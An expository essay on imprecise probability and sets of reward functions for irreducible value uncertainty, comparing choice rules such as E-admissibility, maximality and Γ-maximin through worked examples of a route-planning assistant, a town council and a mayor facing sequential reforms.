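# Imprecise probabilities and sets of reward functions for value uncertainty that evidence cannot settle

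## What it means to represent value uncertainty by a set

Value uncertainty is uncertainty about what matters, as distinct from uncertainty about what will happen. A doctor may know exactly what a treatment will do and still not know whether two years of life in pain are worth more than one year without pain. Designers of artificial agents face the same problem, because an agent built to maximise something needs an objective, and people can rarely write down exactly what they want. The standard approach is to list the hypotheses about what matters, assign each a probability, and choose the action with the highest probability-weighted average value.

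In imprecise probability models, an agent holds a set of probability distributions, or a set of rival scales of value, and puts no weights on the members, so a hypothesis need not have a single probability. Statisticians, economists and engineers use these models for factual uncertainty, and philosophers have argued about them for decades. Applying them to values raises the further question of whether a set is better than a single distribution at representing uncertainty that no evidence can settle.

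### One distribution

Take an assistant that plans car journeys for one user. It can choose a mountain road, short and sometimes icy, or a valley road, long and safe. The assistant knows everything relevant about the roads. It does not know whether its user cares more about speed or about safety. Each of those possibilities is a value hypothesis, meaning a complete assignment of worth to outcomes that might be the right one. Written as numbers that an artificial agent can maximise, a value hypothesis becomes a reward function. Here are two:

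| | Mountain road | Valley road |
|---|---|---|
| Reward if the user cares more about speed | 10 | 4 |
| Reward if the user cares more about safety | 0 | 6 |

(The table takes for granted that a point in one row is worth the same as a point in the other, an assumption that gets much harder to defend when the rows stand for moral theories.)

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. If the assistant's credence in the speed hypothesis is p, its credence in the safety hypothesis is 1 − p, since exactly one of the two is right. An agent's prior is the set of credences it holds before some evidence arrives. The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible rewards, each multiplied by the credence in the corresponding hypothesis. So the mountain road has an expected value of 10p and the valley road 4p + 6(1 − p), which is 6 − 2p. The two are equal at p =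 0.5. An assistant with a prior of p = 0.6 gets 6 for the mountain road and 4.8 for the valley road, and takes the mountain road.

Now the user asks whether the road is icy. Suppose a user who cares more about speed asks this before 20% of trips, and one who cares more about safety asks before 60%. Conditionalisation sets the new credence in a hypothesis to the probability of the hypothesis and the evidence together, divided by the probability of the evidence. The credence that the user cares more about speed is now 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.24), or one third. The expected value of the mountain route drops to 3.3 and that of the valley route rises to 5.3, so the assistant switches to the valley.

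### Many distributions

Nothing in the story supports 0.6 over 0.55 or 0.7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) raises the same problem for a forecast of global temperature in 2080, asking why the right credence would be 0.75 rather than 0.75001. A single number also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. A coin that has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses and a coin that nobody has ever tossed both get a credence of 0.5, though we have far more evidence about the first.

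A credal set is a set of probability distributions that together represent one agent's beliefs, with no weights among them. The lower expectation of an option is the smallest expected value that any member of the set gives it, and the upper expectation is the largest. If the assistant's set contains every p from 0.2 to 0.8, the lower and upper expectations are 2 and 8 for the mountain road, and 4.4 and 5.6 for the valley road. Some members favour one road and some the other, so expected value alone no longer determines the route. Several choice rules exist for this situation, and they disagree.

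A credal set is updated by conditionalising each distribution in it on the evidence separately, and the results form the new set. After the question about ice, the member at 0.8 moves to 0.57 and the member at 0.2 to 0.08. Which road is better still depends on the member. If the user asks again before the next trip, and the second question is independent evidence of the same strength, the range becomes 0.03 to 0.31, and the valley is then the better choice under every member. Evidence can therefore bring a credal set to agreement even though the set did not start from a single number.

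Philosophers often picture the set as a committee. Each member has firm opinions, hears the same evidence as the others and revises independently, and the agent's state of belief is the state of the whole committee. The picture is good, but people who use it are tempted to record only the range of answers to one question and discard the members' individual opinions. Suppose a resurfaced mountain road is worth half a point more than the old one on either reward function. Its expected value ranges from 2.5 to 8.5, and the old road's from 2 to 8. The intervals overlap almost completely, yet every member ranks the resurfaced road higher, because each uses its own p for both roads.

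In *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*, Wheeler compares two credal sets for a tossed soup can, which may land top up, top down or on its side. One set is spanned by six distributions and the other by three of those six. Both give the same probability intervals, 0.15 to 0.50 for top up, 0.25 to 0.60 for the side, and 0.15 to 0.50 for top down. But a bet that pays 1 if the can lands on its side and loses 1 if it lands top down has an upper expectation of 0.45 in the larger set and 0.35 in the smaller. If the alternative is a sure payment of 0.40, every member of the smaller set favours the payment, while some members of the larger set favour the bet. If the three landings were value hypotheses, an agent that stored only the interval for each would lose information relevant to what it should do.

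### Priors over reward functions, or reward functions themselves

The sets discussed so far contain priors, which are distributions over reward functions. A set could instead contain reward functions themselves, without probabilities. According to *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), some machine learning methods infer a distribution over reward functions and maximise the expected reward, while others prepare for the worst case over a set of reward functions. The philosopher Isaac Levi, a major contributor to the theory of credal sets, allowed an agent to have several permissible probability distributions and several permissible utility functions, with every pairing of the two permissible (*Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, 1999).

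For a single choice, a credal set and a set of reward functions are equivalent. Each prior in the credal set yields an average reward function, and maximising that function leads to the same choice as maximising expected reward under the prior. For example, the prior at 0.8 yields a function that gives the mountain 8 and the valley 4.4. Replacing every prior with its average function therefore leaves the lower expectations, upper expectations and disagreements unchanged. Conversely, a reward function behaves like a prior that gives it probability 1.

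The equivalence extends to long plans by a theorem that Ramachandran and Amir proved in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for programs that infer an expert's reward function from the expert's behaviour. A policy is a fixed rule that assigns an action to each state. The total reward it collects is a weighted sum of the states' rewards, V = w · R, where the weights depend on how often and how soon the policy reaches each state, not on the rewards. Averaging over a distribution of reward functions therefore leaves the weights unchanged, so E[w · R] = w · E[R], and the policy that does best on average is the one that does best for the mean reward function. The theorem assumes that the distribution stays fixed, so it covers any plan in which the agent learns nothing more about the reward along the way.

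The mean is a tool for calculation, though, and need not be a value hypothesis that anyone takes seriously. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports a finding by Choi and Kim that optimising the mean reward can lead to behaviour inconsistent with the expert's own. Something similar happens in the journey planner example if we add a middle road worth 8 to the user who cares more about speed and 5 to the one who cares more about safety. Neither user would rank it first, yet it has the highest expected value for every prior between 0.2 and about 0.71.

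A set of priors therefore corresponds to the set of averages they produce, which is larger than the list of hypotheses the priors are about. A list containing only the speed function and the safety function has no member that ranks the middle road best. Levi required credal sets to be convex, meaning that a set containing two distributions also contains every weighted average of them, because he saw averages as potential resolutions of the conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* finds his reasons for singling out averages less than clear, and averaging can also lose a judgment that both distributions share. Suppose one distribution gives two claims a credence of 1/3 each, another gives them 2/3 each, and both treat the claims as independent. An even mixture gives each claim 1/2 and their conjunction 5/18, but independence requires 1/4.

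The equivalence no longer holds once the assistant can learn. Compare an assistant with a prior of p = 0.5 and an assistant that is certain its user values both roads at 5. Their average reward functions are identical, so both are indifferent between the roads. When the user asks about ice, the uncertain assistant drops to p = 0.25 and now values the mountain road at 2.5 and the valley road at 5.5, while the certain one still values both at 5. Before that, the uncertain assistant, unlike the certain one, also had a reason to ask the user directly, because a reliable answer would have raised its expected value from 5 to 8.

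Like the certain assistant, bare reward functions have no credences that evidence can shift. Evidence can only rule a function out, and strictly it does so only when the evidence would have been impossible if that function were the right one. Suppose the user asks about ice before ten trips in a row. The combined evidence favours the safety hypothesis by about 59,000 to 1, and even the member of the credal set that began with a credence of 0.8 in speed now gives it less than one in ten thousand. A set of just the two reward functions still contains both, because a user who cares more about speed might conceivably ask ten times. A designer can add a cutoff that deletes functions that make the evidence too improbable, but would then have to justify that number too.

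### What kind of unsettledness

A set may have to represent three different situations, which are easy to confuse. In the simplest, there is a fact about what the user values, and the assistant can find it out by asking or by watching the user for a while.

Alternatively, there may be a fact that nobody can find out. A user who always takes the mountain road may care about speed, or may care about safety and wrongly believe that the mountain road is safer. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) describe this as the basic obstacle to learning rewards from behaviour. Without a correct model of how people's goals turn into actions, many combinations of goal and planning error explain the same behaviour. Their remedy is to collect behaviour on tasks where the rewards are already known and train a model to map one to the other. That makes some hidden values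 discoverable, provided that new behaviour resembles the old and that somebody could label the rewards. When no obtainable evidence can distinguish the hypotheses, the uncertainty is irreducible. If two hypotheses give every possible observation the same probability, conditionalising never changes the ratio between their credences, so a prior of 0.6 stays at 0.6 and a range of 0.2 to 0.8 stays at 0.2 to 0.8.

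Finally, the user may have no settled trade-off between minutes and risk. The two roads can then be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. The usual test, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to improve one option slightly. Resurfacing the mountain road would make it the better choice if the roads were equally good, but need not if they are incomparable. A single prior of 0.5 fails to reproduce this, because it ties the roads at 5 each and then puts the resurfaced one ahead at 5.5. The set of priors from 0.2 to 0.8 does reproduce it, because some members favor each road both before and after the resurfacing. But p is now one acceptable weighting among several. It can't be a credence that the user cares more about speed, because there is no such fact to have a credence in.

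Those distinctions concern the values. Another, due to Levi, concerns the believer. In Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, a belief is imprecise when the agent has, or is committed to having, one exact probability that nobody has managed to measure. The set then lists guesses about the contents of a "black box". A belief is indeterminate when the agent, with full self-knowledge, treats several distributions as permissible for working out expected values. Levi thought that even superhuman reasoners should sometimes be in that state, out of "a very clear and cool judgment" that the evidence supports no particular number. (The usual label "imprecise probability" covers both, which doesn't help.)

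Indeterminate beliefs allow choices that a single hidden probability does not. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black for a $100 prize, and would also rather bet on black-or-yellow than on red-or-yellow. If they had a single hidden probability for each color, the first preference would require red to be more likely than black and the second would require black to be more likely than red, so no such probabilities could fit both. An agent with indeterminate beliefs can make both choices without contradiction, since each is supported by some permissible distribution.

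Levi's distinction is independent of whether a value fact can be discovered. An assistant can have indeterminate beliefs about a preference it could learn by asking, and it can assign a precise probability of 0.6 to one it could never learn. Irreducible uncertainty does affect how long indeterminacy lasts. If sparse evidence is a good reason not to assign a precise probability, and no more evidence can be obtained, the indeterminacy is permanent.

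The rival view is that one sharp prior is always enough, because an agent uncertain about the world or about value can put a single distribution over the possibilities, update it on any available evidence, and maximise expected value. On this view a credal set is unfinished, since putting weights on its members would give a single distribution again.

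## Choosing between two values that have no agreed weighting

Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, rejected the demand for weights on the members of a credal set, using an argument that the statistician Leonard Savage had sketched earlier. Suppose two people hold different distributions and agree to suspend judgment between them so that they can reason together. If they then give one distribution a weight of 0.3 and the other 0.7, the weighted average is a third distribution, so they have adopted a new opinion and are no longer suspending judgment. Levi concluded that probability judgments are neither true nor false, so there is nothing for the extra weights to be probabilities of. He held the same view of value judgments.

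The argument suits conflicts where no fact settles how to weigh the two values. It has much less force for the journey planner whose user does care more about speed, because a weight on that claim is an ordinary credence in something true or false. So Levi's theory of value conflict best fits an agent whose trade-off is unsettled, though that agent still has to act.

### Choosing before the conflict is over

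Levi proposed his rule for such choices in 1974, and *Hard Choices* (Levi 1986) extended it to moral dilemmas, scientific inference and social choice. Levi rejected the prevailing assumption that an agent's values always come with a single ranking, so that every conflict between them can be resolved. People often have to act before they have balanced their values, and a rational act in that position only has to be admissible, not the best available. An act is admissible if the agent's own beliefs and values don't rule it out.

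Values constrain how an agent may rank its options, but they rarely leave only one ranking. *Value Structures*, a chapter of *Hard Choices*, gives the case of Jones, who owes Smith money and believes in repaying debts. That commitment requires him to rank paying by cash and paying by cheque above not paying. It leaves open how cash compares with a cheque, which is different from ranking them equal.

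*The Second Worst in Practical Conflict* (Levi, 2004) points out that Buridan's ass, faced with two equally good options, does the best it can whichever one it takes. When someone is torn between two values, however, each choice is the wrong one on some ranking that the person still takes seriously.

Levi's main example concerns the Iraq War. George wants to stay the course and Tony wants to cut and run. Both rank a phased withdrawal between the two, and they have to act together. An expected-value scale has no natural zero or unit, so Levi set each man's favourite option to 1 and his least favourite to 0. If phased withdrawal scores below 0.5 on both scales, Levi called it second worst. George and Tony agree on how good each outcome would be and disagree about how likely it is, but Levi applied the same test to disagreements over values.

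If George's scale has weight α and Tony's has weight 1 − α, staying the course scores α and cutting and running scores 1 − α, so at least one of them scores 0.5 or more. Phased withdrawal scores a weighted average of two numbers below 0.5, so its score is always below 0.5. No weighting makes it the best option, so Levi would prohibit this compromise.

He also mistakenly wrote that being second worst is necessary for this prohibition, as well as sufficient. Suppose George gives the withdrawal 0.6 and Tony gives it 0.1. It is not second worst by Levi's definition, because George puts it above the halfway mark. Its weighted score is 0.1 + 0.5α, which is at least as high as that of staying the course only when α is at most 0.2, and that of cutting and running only when α is at least 0.6. No α meets both conditions, so the withdrawal is never the best option. The exact condition for prohibition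 is x + y < 1.

Neither man ranks phased withdrawal first, so, like the middle road in the journey planner's case, it can be best only under an average. If the set contained no averages, phased withdrawal would fail even if each man gave it 0.9. Levi argued that the set must include the averages because they preserve every comparison on which the two men agree, and because excluding them would rule out possibilities that neither man has given a reason to rule out.

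### Four plans for one site

Suppose a town council has one empty site and cares about housing and green space. Plan A is a block of flats, plan B is a park, and plan C is a few houses around a small lawn. Plan D is the same block as plan A but one storey lower, with the old trees outside cut down. The council has no view on how housing trades off against green space, so it treats every weight w from 0 to 1 on housing as permissible, with 1 − w on green space. V(x, w) is the weighted score of plan x. A plan's regret under a given weighting is the best available score under that weighting minus the plan's own score.

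| Plan | Scores (housing, green space) | V(x, w) | Lower expectation | Upper expectation | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 10w | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | (0, 10) | 10 − 10w | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| D | (9, −1) | 10w − 1 | −1 | 9 | 11 |

A council with a single weighting would choose A if w were above 0.5 and B if w were below 0.5, and would be indifferent between them at 0.5. It would not choose C or D under any single weighting. A council with the whole set of weightings needs a rule for choosing, and five are in common use.

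| Rule | When the agent may choose x | Plans left |
|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | no y has a lower expectation above x's upper expectation | A, B, C, D |
| Maximality | no single y has V(y, w) > V(x, w) for every w | A, B, C |
| E-admissibility | for at least one w, V(x, w) ≥ V(y, w) for every y | A, B |
| Γ-maximin | x has the highest lower expectation | C |
| Minimax regret | x has the smallest largest regret | C |

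Interval dominance removes nothing here, because the highest lower expectation is C's 4 and no plan has an upper expectation below that. Even D survives, although it is one point worse than A under every weighting, because the rule compares only the ranges, which overlap as they did for the old and the resurfaced mountain road. The rule is useful because it is fast. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, counts 2n calculations of a lower or upper expectation for n options, against n² − n for maximality. He also proves that maximality and E-admissibility would remove any option that interval dominance removes, so a planner can run it first to shorten the list.

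Maximality compares plans under the same weighting, so it rules out D. It does not rule out C, because neither A nor B beats C at every weighting in the set. A beats C only when w is above 0.4, and B does so only when w is below 0.6.

E-admissibility requires a single weighting under which C does at least as well as every rival. No such weighting exists, because C does at least as well as A only when w is at most 0.4, and at least as well as B only when w is at least 0.6. Maximality reverses the order of the quantifiers, requiring only that for each rival there be some weighting under which C does at least as well, and that weighting can differ from rival to rival.

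Narrowing the set of weightings can make the rules give the same result. If the council could agree that housing deserves a weight of at least 0.45, A would beat C under every remaining weighting, and maximality would remove C as well. The rules give different results only when the permissible weights on housing extend down to 0.4 and up to 0.6. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003) use almost the same three options, with probabilities from 0.25 to 0.75, and find the same difference between the rules.

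### The quarrel over plan C

Levi objects that maximality ignores how good the middle option is. He compares two gambles and the option of not betting. Which gamble wins depends on which of two hypotheses is true, and any probability for the hypotheses is permissible. In one version each gamble wins $55 or loses $45, and in the other each wins $45 or loses $55. Converted to the council's scale, not betting is a compromise that scores 4.5 on both values in the $55 version and 5.5 in the $45 version. Maximality permits the compromise in both versions, but E-admissibility permits it only in the $45 version, where it is the best option for a weighting near one half.

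In the council example, the complaint is stronger if we replace C with a plan that scores 0.1 on both housing and green space. A scores 0 when all the weight is on green space, and B scores 0 when all the weight is on housing. Neither beats the new plan under every weighting, so maximality permits the council to choose it.

In his 1980 book, Levi allowed maximality in certain special cases, but he withdrew the exception after criticism from Teddy Seidenfeld, a statistician and philosopher at Carnegie Mellon. He argues for E-admissibility by analogy with belief. Just as nobody should accept a claim that their own beliefs rule out as impossible, nobody should choose an option that is not optimal on any evaluation they regard as permissible.

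The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen defends maximality in *Reason and Justice* (2017). He distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every alternative, from a maximal one, which is an option that no alternative is better than. When a ranking has gaps, there may be no optimal option, and an agent who insists on one cannot choose anything. Sen requires only that the agent not choose an option when a better one is available. The council that builds C meets this requirement because its own values don't rank A or B above C.

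Peter Walley, who wrote the standard statistical treatment of imprecise probability (1991), arrived at the same rule through prices. As Troffaes explains Walley's account, an agent prefers one option to another when it would pay something to swap the second for the first. The council wouldn't pay anything to swap C for A or for B, so choosing C doesn't go against any of its preferences.

Maximality also behaves more predictably when the list of options changes. Economists who study choice rules often require that an option acceptable in each of two menus stay acceptable when the menus are combined. E-admissibility violates this requirement, since C is acceptable against A alone and against B alone but not against both. Stewart's *Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier* shows the same reversal with the earlier urn of 30 red balls, whose other 60 are now yellow or blue. One bet pays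 3 on red or blue, another pays 3 on red or yellow, and a third option pays a certain 1.5. The third option may be best against either bet alone, but the bets' expected values always add up to 4, so one of them is worth at least 2 and the third option can't be best against both.

Levi accepted the reversal, and his explanation seems right. An agent who entertains both low and high weights on housing can reasonably choose C over A because of the low weights and C over B because of the high ones, without committing to either for other decisions. An agent with one sharp weighting can't make both choices, since a weight on housing low enough to favour C over A ranks B above C. If indeterminacy is a real state of mind, a requirement designed for agents with a single ranking doesn't apply to agents in that state.

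The choice between maximality and E-admissibility depends on whether the scores mean anything beyond their order. Suppose the council knew only that housing ranks the plans A, C, B and green space ranks them B, C, A. It couldn't tell whether C was a 4 or a 6, so it couldn't distinguish the bicycle shed from a good mixed development. Levi himself observes that the maximal options are those that come out on top in at least one complete ranking consistent with the agreed comparisons. So maximality suits an agent that has only the comparisons, while E-admissibility suits one whose values also specify how far apart the options are. The example gives the council those distances, so ignoring them to keep the bicycle shed permissible is hard to defend.

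Not everyone accepts Sen's rule, even for bare rankings. *Optimization and Beyond* (2024) concludes that being maximal doesn't justify a choice when the ranking has gaps. It considers only orderings and sets aside whether Levi's rule does any better.

Γ-maximin and minimax regret avoid that dispute because they usually select a single option. (Γ is the statisticians' symbol for the set of distributions.) The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin recommended Γ-maximin as the rule for unreliable probabilities, so on their view the council must build C, which maximality only permits. However, both rules require the two values to share a scale.

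Adding 5 to every plan's green-space score moves the zero but changes no comparison between plans. A becomes (10, 5), B (0, 15), C (4, 9) and D (9, 4). The lower expectations become 5, 0, 4 and 4, so Γ-maximin switches from C to A. The shift doesn't affect minimax regret, which uses only differences in scores, but a change of units can. Doubling the original green-space scores makes the largest regrets 20 for A, 10 for B, 12 for C and 22 for D, so the choice moves from C to B.

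E-admissibility and maximality give the same answers throughout. As long as every weighting is permissible, changing the units only relabels the weightings. This is a considerable advantage when nobody can say how many points of housing equal a point of green space.

### Tossing a coin

Suppose the council tosses a fair coin and builds the flats on heads and the park on tails. Under weighting w, the toss has an expected value of half of 10w plus half of 10 − 10w, which is 5 for every w, so it beats C by one point under every weighting. Any other lottery that gives the flats a chance strictly between 0.4 and 0.6 also beats C under every weighting, but by less than one point under some weightings.

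Once lotteries are allowed, maximality excludes C, as E-admissibility does. Both rules leave the flats, the park and every lottery between them, all of which tie at 5 when w is 0.5. Γ-maximin and minimax regret switch from C to a fair coin toss between the flats and the park, whose lowest value is 5 and whose largest regret is 5.

The agreement is an instance of a general theorem, which most writers credit to Walley, though Levi cites the statistician Abraham Wald's 1950 book. If the menu contains every lottery over its options, and the set of weightings is convex and includes its boundary, maximality and E-admissibility permit exactly the same options. The reason can be seen in a game where the agent picks a lottery and an opponent then picks the weighting. If C is never best, then for each weighting the agent has some lottery that beats C. By the minimax theorem of game theory, there is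 then a single lottery that beats C under every weighting.

Both conditions on the set matter. Suppose the only permissible weightings are the two extremes, all housing or all green space. E-admissibility then permits only A and B, since each is the unique best option at one extreme. The fair coin scores 5 at both extremes, and no lottery does better at both, so it is maximal but not E-admissible.

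Schervish and colleagues re-prove the theorem and illustrate its boundary condition with three options, whose scores on three values are (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), (1, 0, 0) and (−1.8, 1.2, 0.2). The set of weightings gives the first value a weight of at most one third and the second at most twice the weight of the first. When the first value's weight is 0.2 or less, the set excludes weightings that give the second exactly twice the weight of the first. The third option would tie for best only at those excluded weightings, so E-admissibility rejects it. Maximality keeps it, because no lottery over the other two options beats it under every weighting in the set. With a finite list of options, the two rules can disagree in this way only if the set contains part of its edge but not all of it. The council's set runs from 0 to 1 and includes both ends, so this cannot happen there.

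The theorem settles the dispute only if agents really have the lotteries as options. Walley thought it reasonable to assume that they do. Levi replied that such menus are the exception, and that if every menu contained all its lotteries, nobody would ever face a choice between just two things. His reply is surprising, because the coin is the most vivid argument against C. In an example from Troffaes, a sure gain of 2.35 is maximal, yet a lottery over two other gambles guarantees an expected 2.40, and he suggests that perhaps the sure gain shouldn't count as optimal. But when the law forbids the council from deciding planning applications by coin, the lottery is no reason to give up C, and the case for E-admissibility has to rest on Levi's argument that no permissible weighting supports C.

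Whether mixing moral options is acceptable varies from case to case. A doctor with one dose and two equally ill patients could split it and help each of them a little, or toss a coin and cure one. Many people would think the coin toss fair, since each patient gets an equal chance of being cured. But if a judge torn between mercy and desert tosses a coin, one of the two considerations has no influence on the sentence, and the prisoner can reasonably complain that nothing about his case decided it.

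The arithmetic assumes that a lottery's score on each value is the average of its prizes' scores, and that every permissible evaluation is a weighted sum. These examples put both assumptions under strain. Suppose the council also takes seriously the idea that a plan is only as good as its weaker score. On that evaluation A and B get 0, D gets −1 and C gets 4. The coin also gets 0, because whichever way it lands, the site serves one value and neglects the other. C is now best on one permissible evaluation and so is E-admissible. People who feel that Levi's rule is unfair to compromises may really be objecting to a set that omits a value, in which case the remedy is to add it. Maximality would admit C without anyone having to identify that value.

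The two rules also differ on carrying out the result of the toss. If the coin lands on tails, the council can still build C instead of the park. Under E-admissibility it may go ahead with the park, which was admissible all along. Under Γ-maximin it now prefers C, because the park's lower expectation is 0 and C's is 4, so it no longer wants to follow the toss.

### Choosing among the admissible

E-admissibility leaves the council with the flats and the park but does not rank them. Levi allowed a second step, in which the agent applies a further criterion only to the options that passed the first test. His usual example was security, measured by the lower expectation. He didn't require this criterion, and he thought that other kinds of security, or other criteria altogether, were also acceptable.

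Walley allowed something similar after maximality, but the result differs. Security applied to the maximal plans selects C. C is not E-admissible, so applying security to the E-admissible plans leaves the flats and the park tied at 0.

The two-step procedure is less consistent across menus than E-admissibility alone, as Levi acknowledged. If the council can build only the flats or C, both are E-admissible and security picks C. If the park is added, C is no longer E-admissible, so the previously rejected flats become a permissible choice. Under a single weighting, adding an option could not make a rejected one permissible.

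The standing objection is that the second step, the appeal to security, implicitly supplies the weights that the agent claimed not to have, since someone who put a weight above 0.5 on housing would also choose the flats over the park. Levi answered that by this stage the agent has used everything its beliefs can contribute, and that the appeal to security expresses a secondary aim. He thought that reading it as a disguised, pessimistic probability assumes that there must be a single probability in the first place.

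He is right on the narrow point that there is no hidden weighting. Choosing by security means picking C over the flats, which would require a weight on housing of at most 0.4, and C over the park, which would require a weight of at least 0.6. No weighting meets both conditions.

Under security, which selects the plan with the highest lower expectation, the council's choice between the flats and the park depends on where the zero of the green-space scale is set. If 1 is added to every plan's green-space score, the lower expectations become 1 for the flats and 0 for the park, so security selects the flats. If 1 is subtracted from the original scores instead, the lower expectations become −1 for the flats and 0 for the park, so security selects the park. Security therefore needs a common zero for the two values, and an agent that can't compare the values has no basis for setting one.

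Levi's defence is also stronger for factual uncertainty than for value conflict. A gambler who is unsure of the odds and dislikes large losses can reasonably let that taste settle what belief leaves open. In a value conflict the tie-breaker is also a value, and one may ask why the council left it out of the set at the start. The council could answer that some concerns count only when weightier ones don't settle the choice. It might take whichever plan is cheaper, without weighing money against housing or green space. This tie-breaker doesn't compare the two values, so the position of the zero doesn't affect it. But the council then has to accept that a saving of one pound is enough to decide between the flats and the park, and that no saving, however large, could bring back plan C.

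## Two offers in sequence and the charge of irrationality

The council made one choice, but an agent whose uncertainty about values never goes away will make many, and a series of choices can go wrong even when each one looks fine. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses this possibility to argue against credal sets. He starts with a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and considers how confident a bystander should be that toothpaste comes next. Elga thinks no perfectly rational agent would answer with a range such as 10% to 80%, though it seems sensible, because nobody has an acceptable account of how someone with that range should act.

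### Two bets and two reforms

Elga's test case is a pair of bets on a claim, for instance that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. The agent knows in advance that it will decide on A and immediately afterwards on B. It cares only about money, and its opinion about the claim stays the same throughout. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent takes at least one of the bets. Taking both brings in $5 whether or not it rains, so refusing both leaves the agent $5 worse off than taking both, and it can see this before the first offer. The agent need not take both, since someone who is nearly sure of rain expects to do better with B alone.

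The same trap exists for value uncertainty. Suppose a mayor who decides alone does not know whether green space or housing matters more. On Tuesday she must sign or reject a building reform that lets owners build over their gardens. On Wednesday she must sign or reject a tree reform that stops them felling mature trees. Let g be a member's credence that green space matters more.

| What she signs | Worth if green space matters more | Worth if housing matters more | Expected value |
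|---|---|---|---|
| Building reform only | −10 | 15 | 15 − 25g |
| Tree reform only | 15 | −10 | 25g − 10 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Elga had to stipulate that the agent's opinion does not change between the offers. If the mayor's uncertainty is irreducible, no stipulation is needed, because she can learn nothing by Wednesday that distinguishes the two hypotheses. The comparison between signing both reforms and signing neither is made separately under each hypothesis, so it holds even if nobody can convert points on one hypothesis into points on the other, provided that the effects of the two reforms are additive.

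A mayor with a sharp credence signs the building reform if g is below 0.6 and the tree reform if g is above 0.4. Every value of g meets at least one of these conditions, so she never rejects both. At 0.45 she signs both, and at 0.7 she signs only the tree reform.

Suppose the mayor has Elga's range, with every g from 0.1 to 0.8 in her credal set, and judges each reform as it arrives. On Tuesday the building reform has an expected value from −5 to 12.5. Rejecting it is better if g is above 0.6, so E-admissibility and maximality, which agree whenever there are only two options, both let her reject it. On Wednesday the tree reform has an expected value from −7.5 to 10. Rejecting it is better if g is below 0.4, so she may reject that too. Both choices are permissible, but they leave her with 0, while accepting both reforms has an expected value of 5 for every g in her set.

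Suppose instead that she picks a complete plan on Monday from the four rows of the table. Every member ranks signing both above signing neither, so both rules now forbid her to reject both. The other three plans remain permissible, because the building reform alone is best when g is at most 0.4, both reforms when g is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the tree reform alone when g is at least 0.6. Only what counts as an option has changed, while her beliefs, values and rule are the same as before.

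### Ways to tie the choices together

Requiring the agent to act on the midpoint of its range would prevent the double refusal. With a midpoint of 0.45, the mayor signs both reforms. Elga replies that this defeats the purpose of having a range. An agent with a range of 10% to 80% for toothpaste would have to value a ticket at exactly $45 if it pays $100 when toothpaste comes up, and if the evidence is too thin for a credence of exactly 45%, it is too thin for that price.

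A less drastic proposal shrinks the credal set after each act to the members on which that act is justified. Rejecting the building reform would leave the mayor with members from 0.6 to 0.8, and accepting the tree reform is the better choice on all of them. Elga objects that her opinion would then change without any evidence. By the same rule, someone who put on a rain poncho would have to become confident of rain, or of a dry day if they put on a suede jacket instead. This objection is good when the members are credences in a matter of fact, but weaker when they are weightings for a trade-off that no fact settles, because a mayor who decides to lean towards green space from now on does not claim to have discovered anything.

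Another approach keeps the set unchanged but requires the acts to fit together. Weatherson's *Decision making with imprecise probabilities* defends one such rule, Caprice, which lets an agent act on any member of the set as long as the whole sequence of acts is optimal under a single member. Rejecting the building reform is optimal only if g is at least 0.6, and rejecting the tree reform only if g is at most 0.4. No member meets both conditions, so Caprice forbids rejecting both reforms and permits the same three rows as the choice among whole plans.

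Elga's objection concerns Sally, who cares only about money and assigns rain a wide range of probabilities. Someone offers her bet B in two situations. In the first she has just refused bet A, and in the second nobody ever offered her A. Her possible winnings and losses from B and her beliefs about rain are the same in both, yet Caprice can forbid her to refuse B in the first but not the second. Elga holds that rationality cannot make different demands on two choices that are alike in every respect the chooser cares about. He raises the same objection against an agent that refuses A while planning to take B, because a bare rule against breaking plans seems to him as arbitrary as one against breaking mirrors.

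Some philosophers defend resolute choice, the view that a rational agent should sometimes carry out an earlier plan even though it now prefers something else. They argue that people who keep to their plans do better at getting what they want. Sally's case is easier than theirs because, with a wide range, she has no preference either way about B on its own. She can therefore let her refusal of A decide what she does about B without ever acting against a preference, and doing so avoids the one result that every member ranks below another. Sally's case may show that rationality doesn't require Caprice, but it gives her no reason to avoid Caprice as a policy.

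Caprice has a drawback that appears over a longer run of choices. Each choice rules out acting on some members of the set, and after enough close decisions the agent behaves just as it would with a single sharp member. Which member that is depends on how the agent happened to lean early on. An agent that may still receive evidence can keep the unused members in case the evidence makes them relevant again. If the uncertainty is irreducible, no evidence will do so, and a defender of sharp credences can reasonably ask what purpose the set served.

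### Replies to Elga

Elga's 2010 paper listed Γ-maximin among the rules that permit refusing both bets. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, withdrew that claim. He credited Teddy Seidenfeld, who had pressed the point by email, and Sahlin and Weirich, whose *Unsharp sharpness* defends the rule against him.

The mayor can check the result by reasoning backward from Wednesday. If she has signed the building reform, adding the tree reform guarantees 5, while rejecting it has a lower expectation of −5, so she will sign the tree reform. If she has rejected the building reform, the tree reform has a lower expectation of −7.5 and rejecting it leaves her at 0, so she will reject it. On Tuesday she is therefore choosing between 5 and 0, and she signs the building reform.

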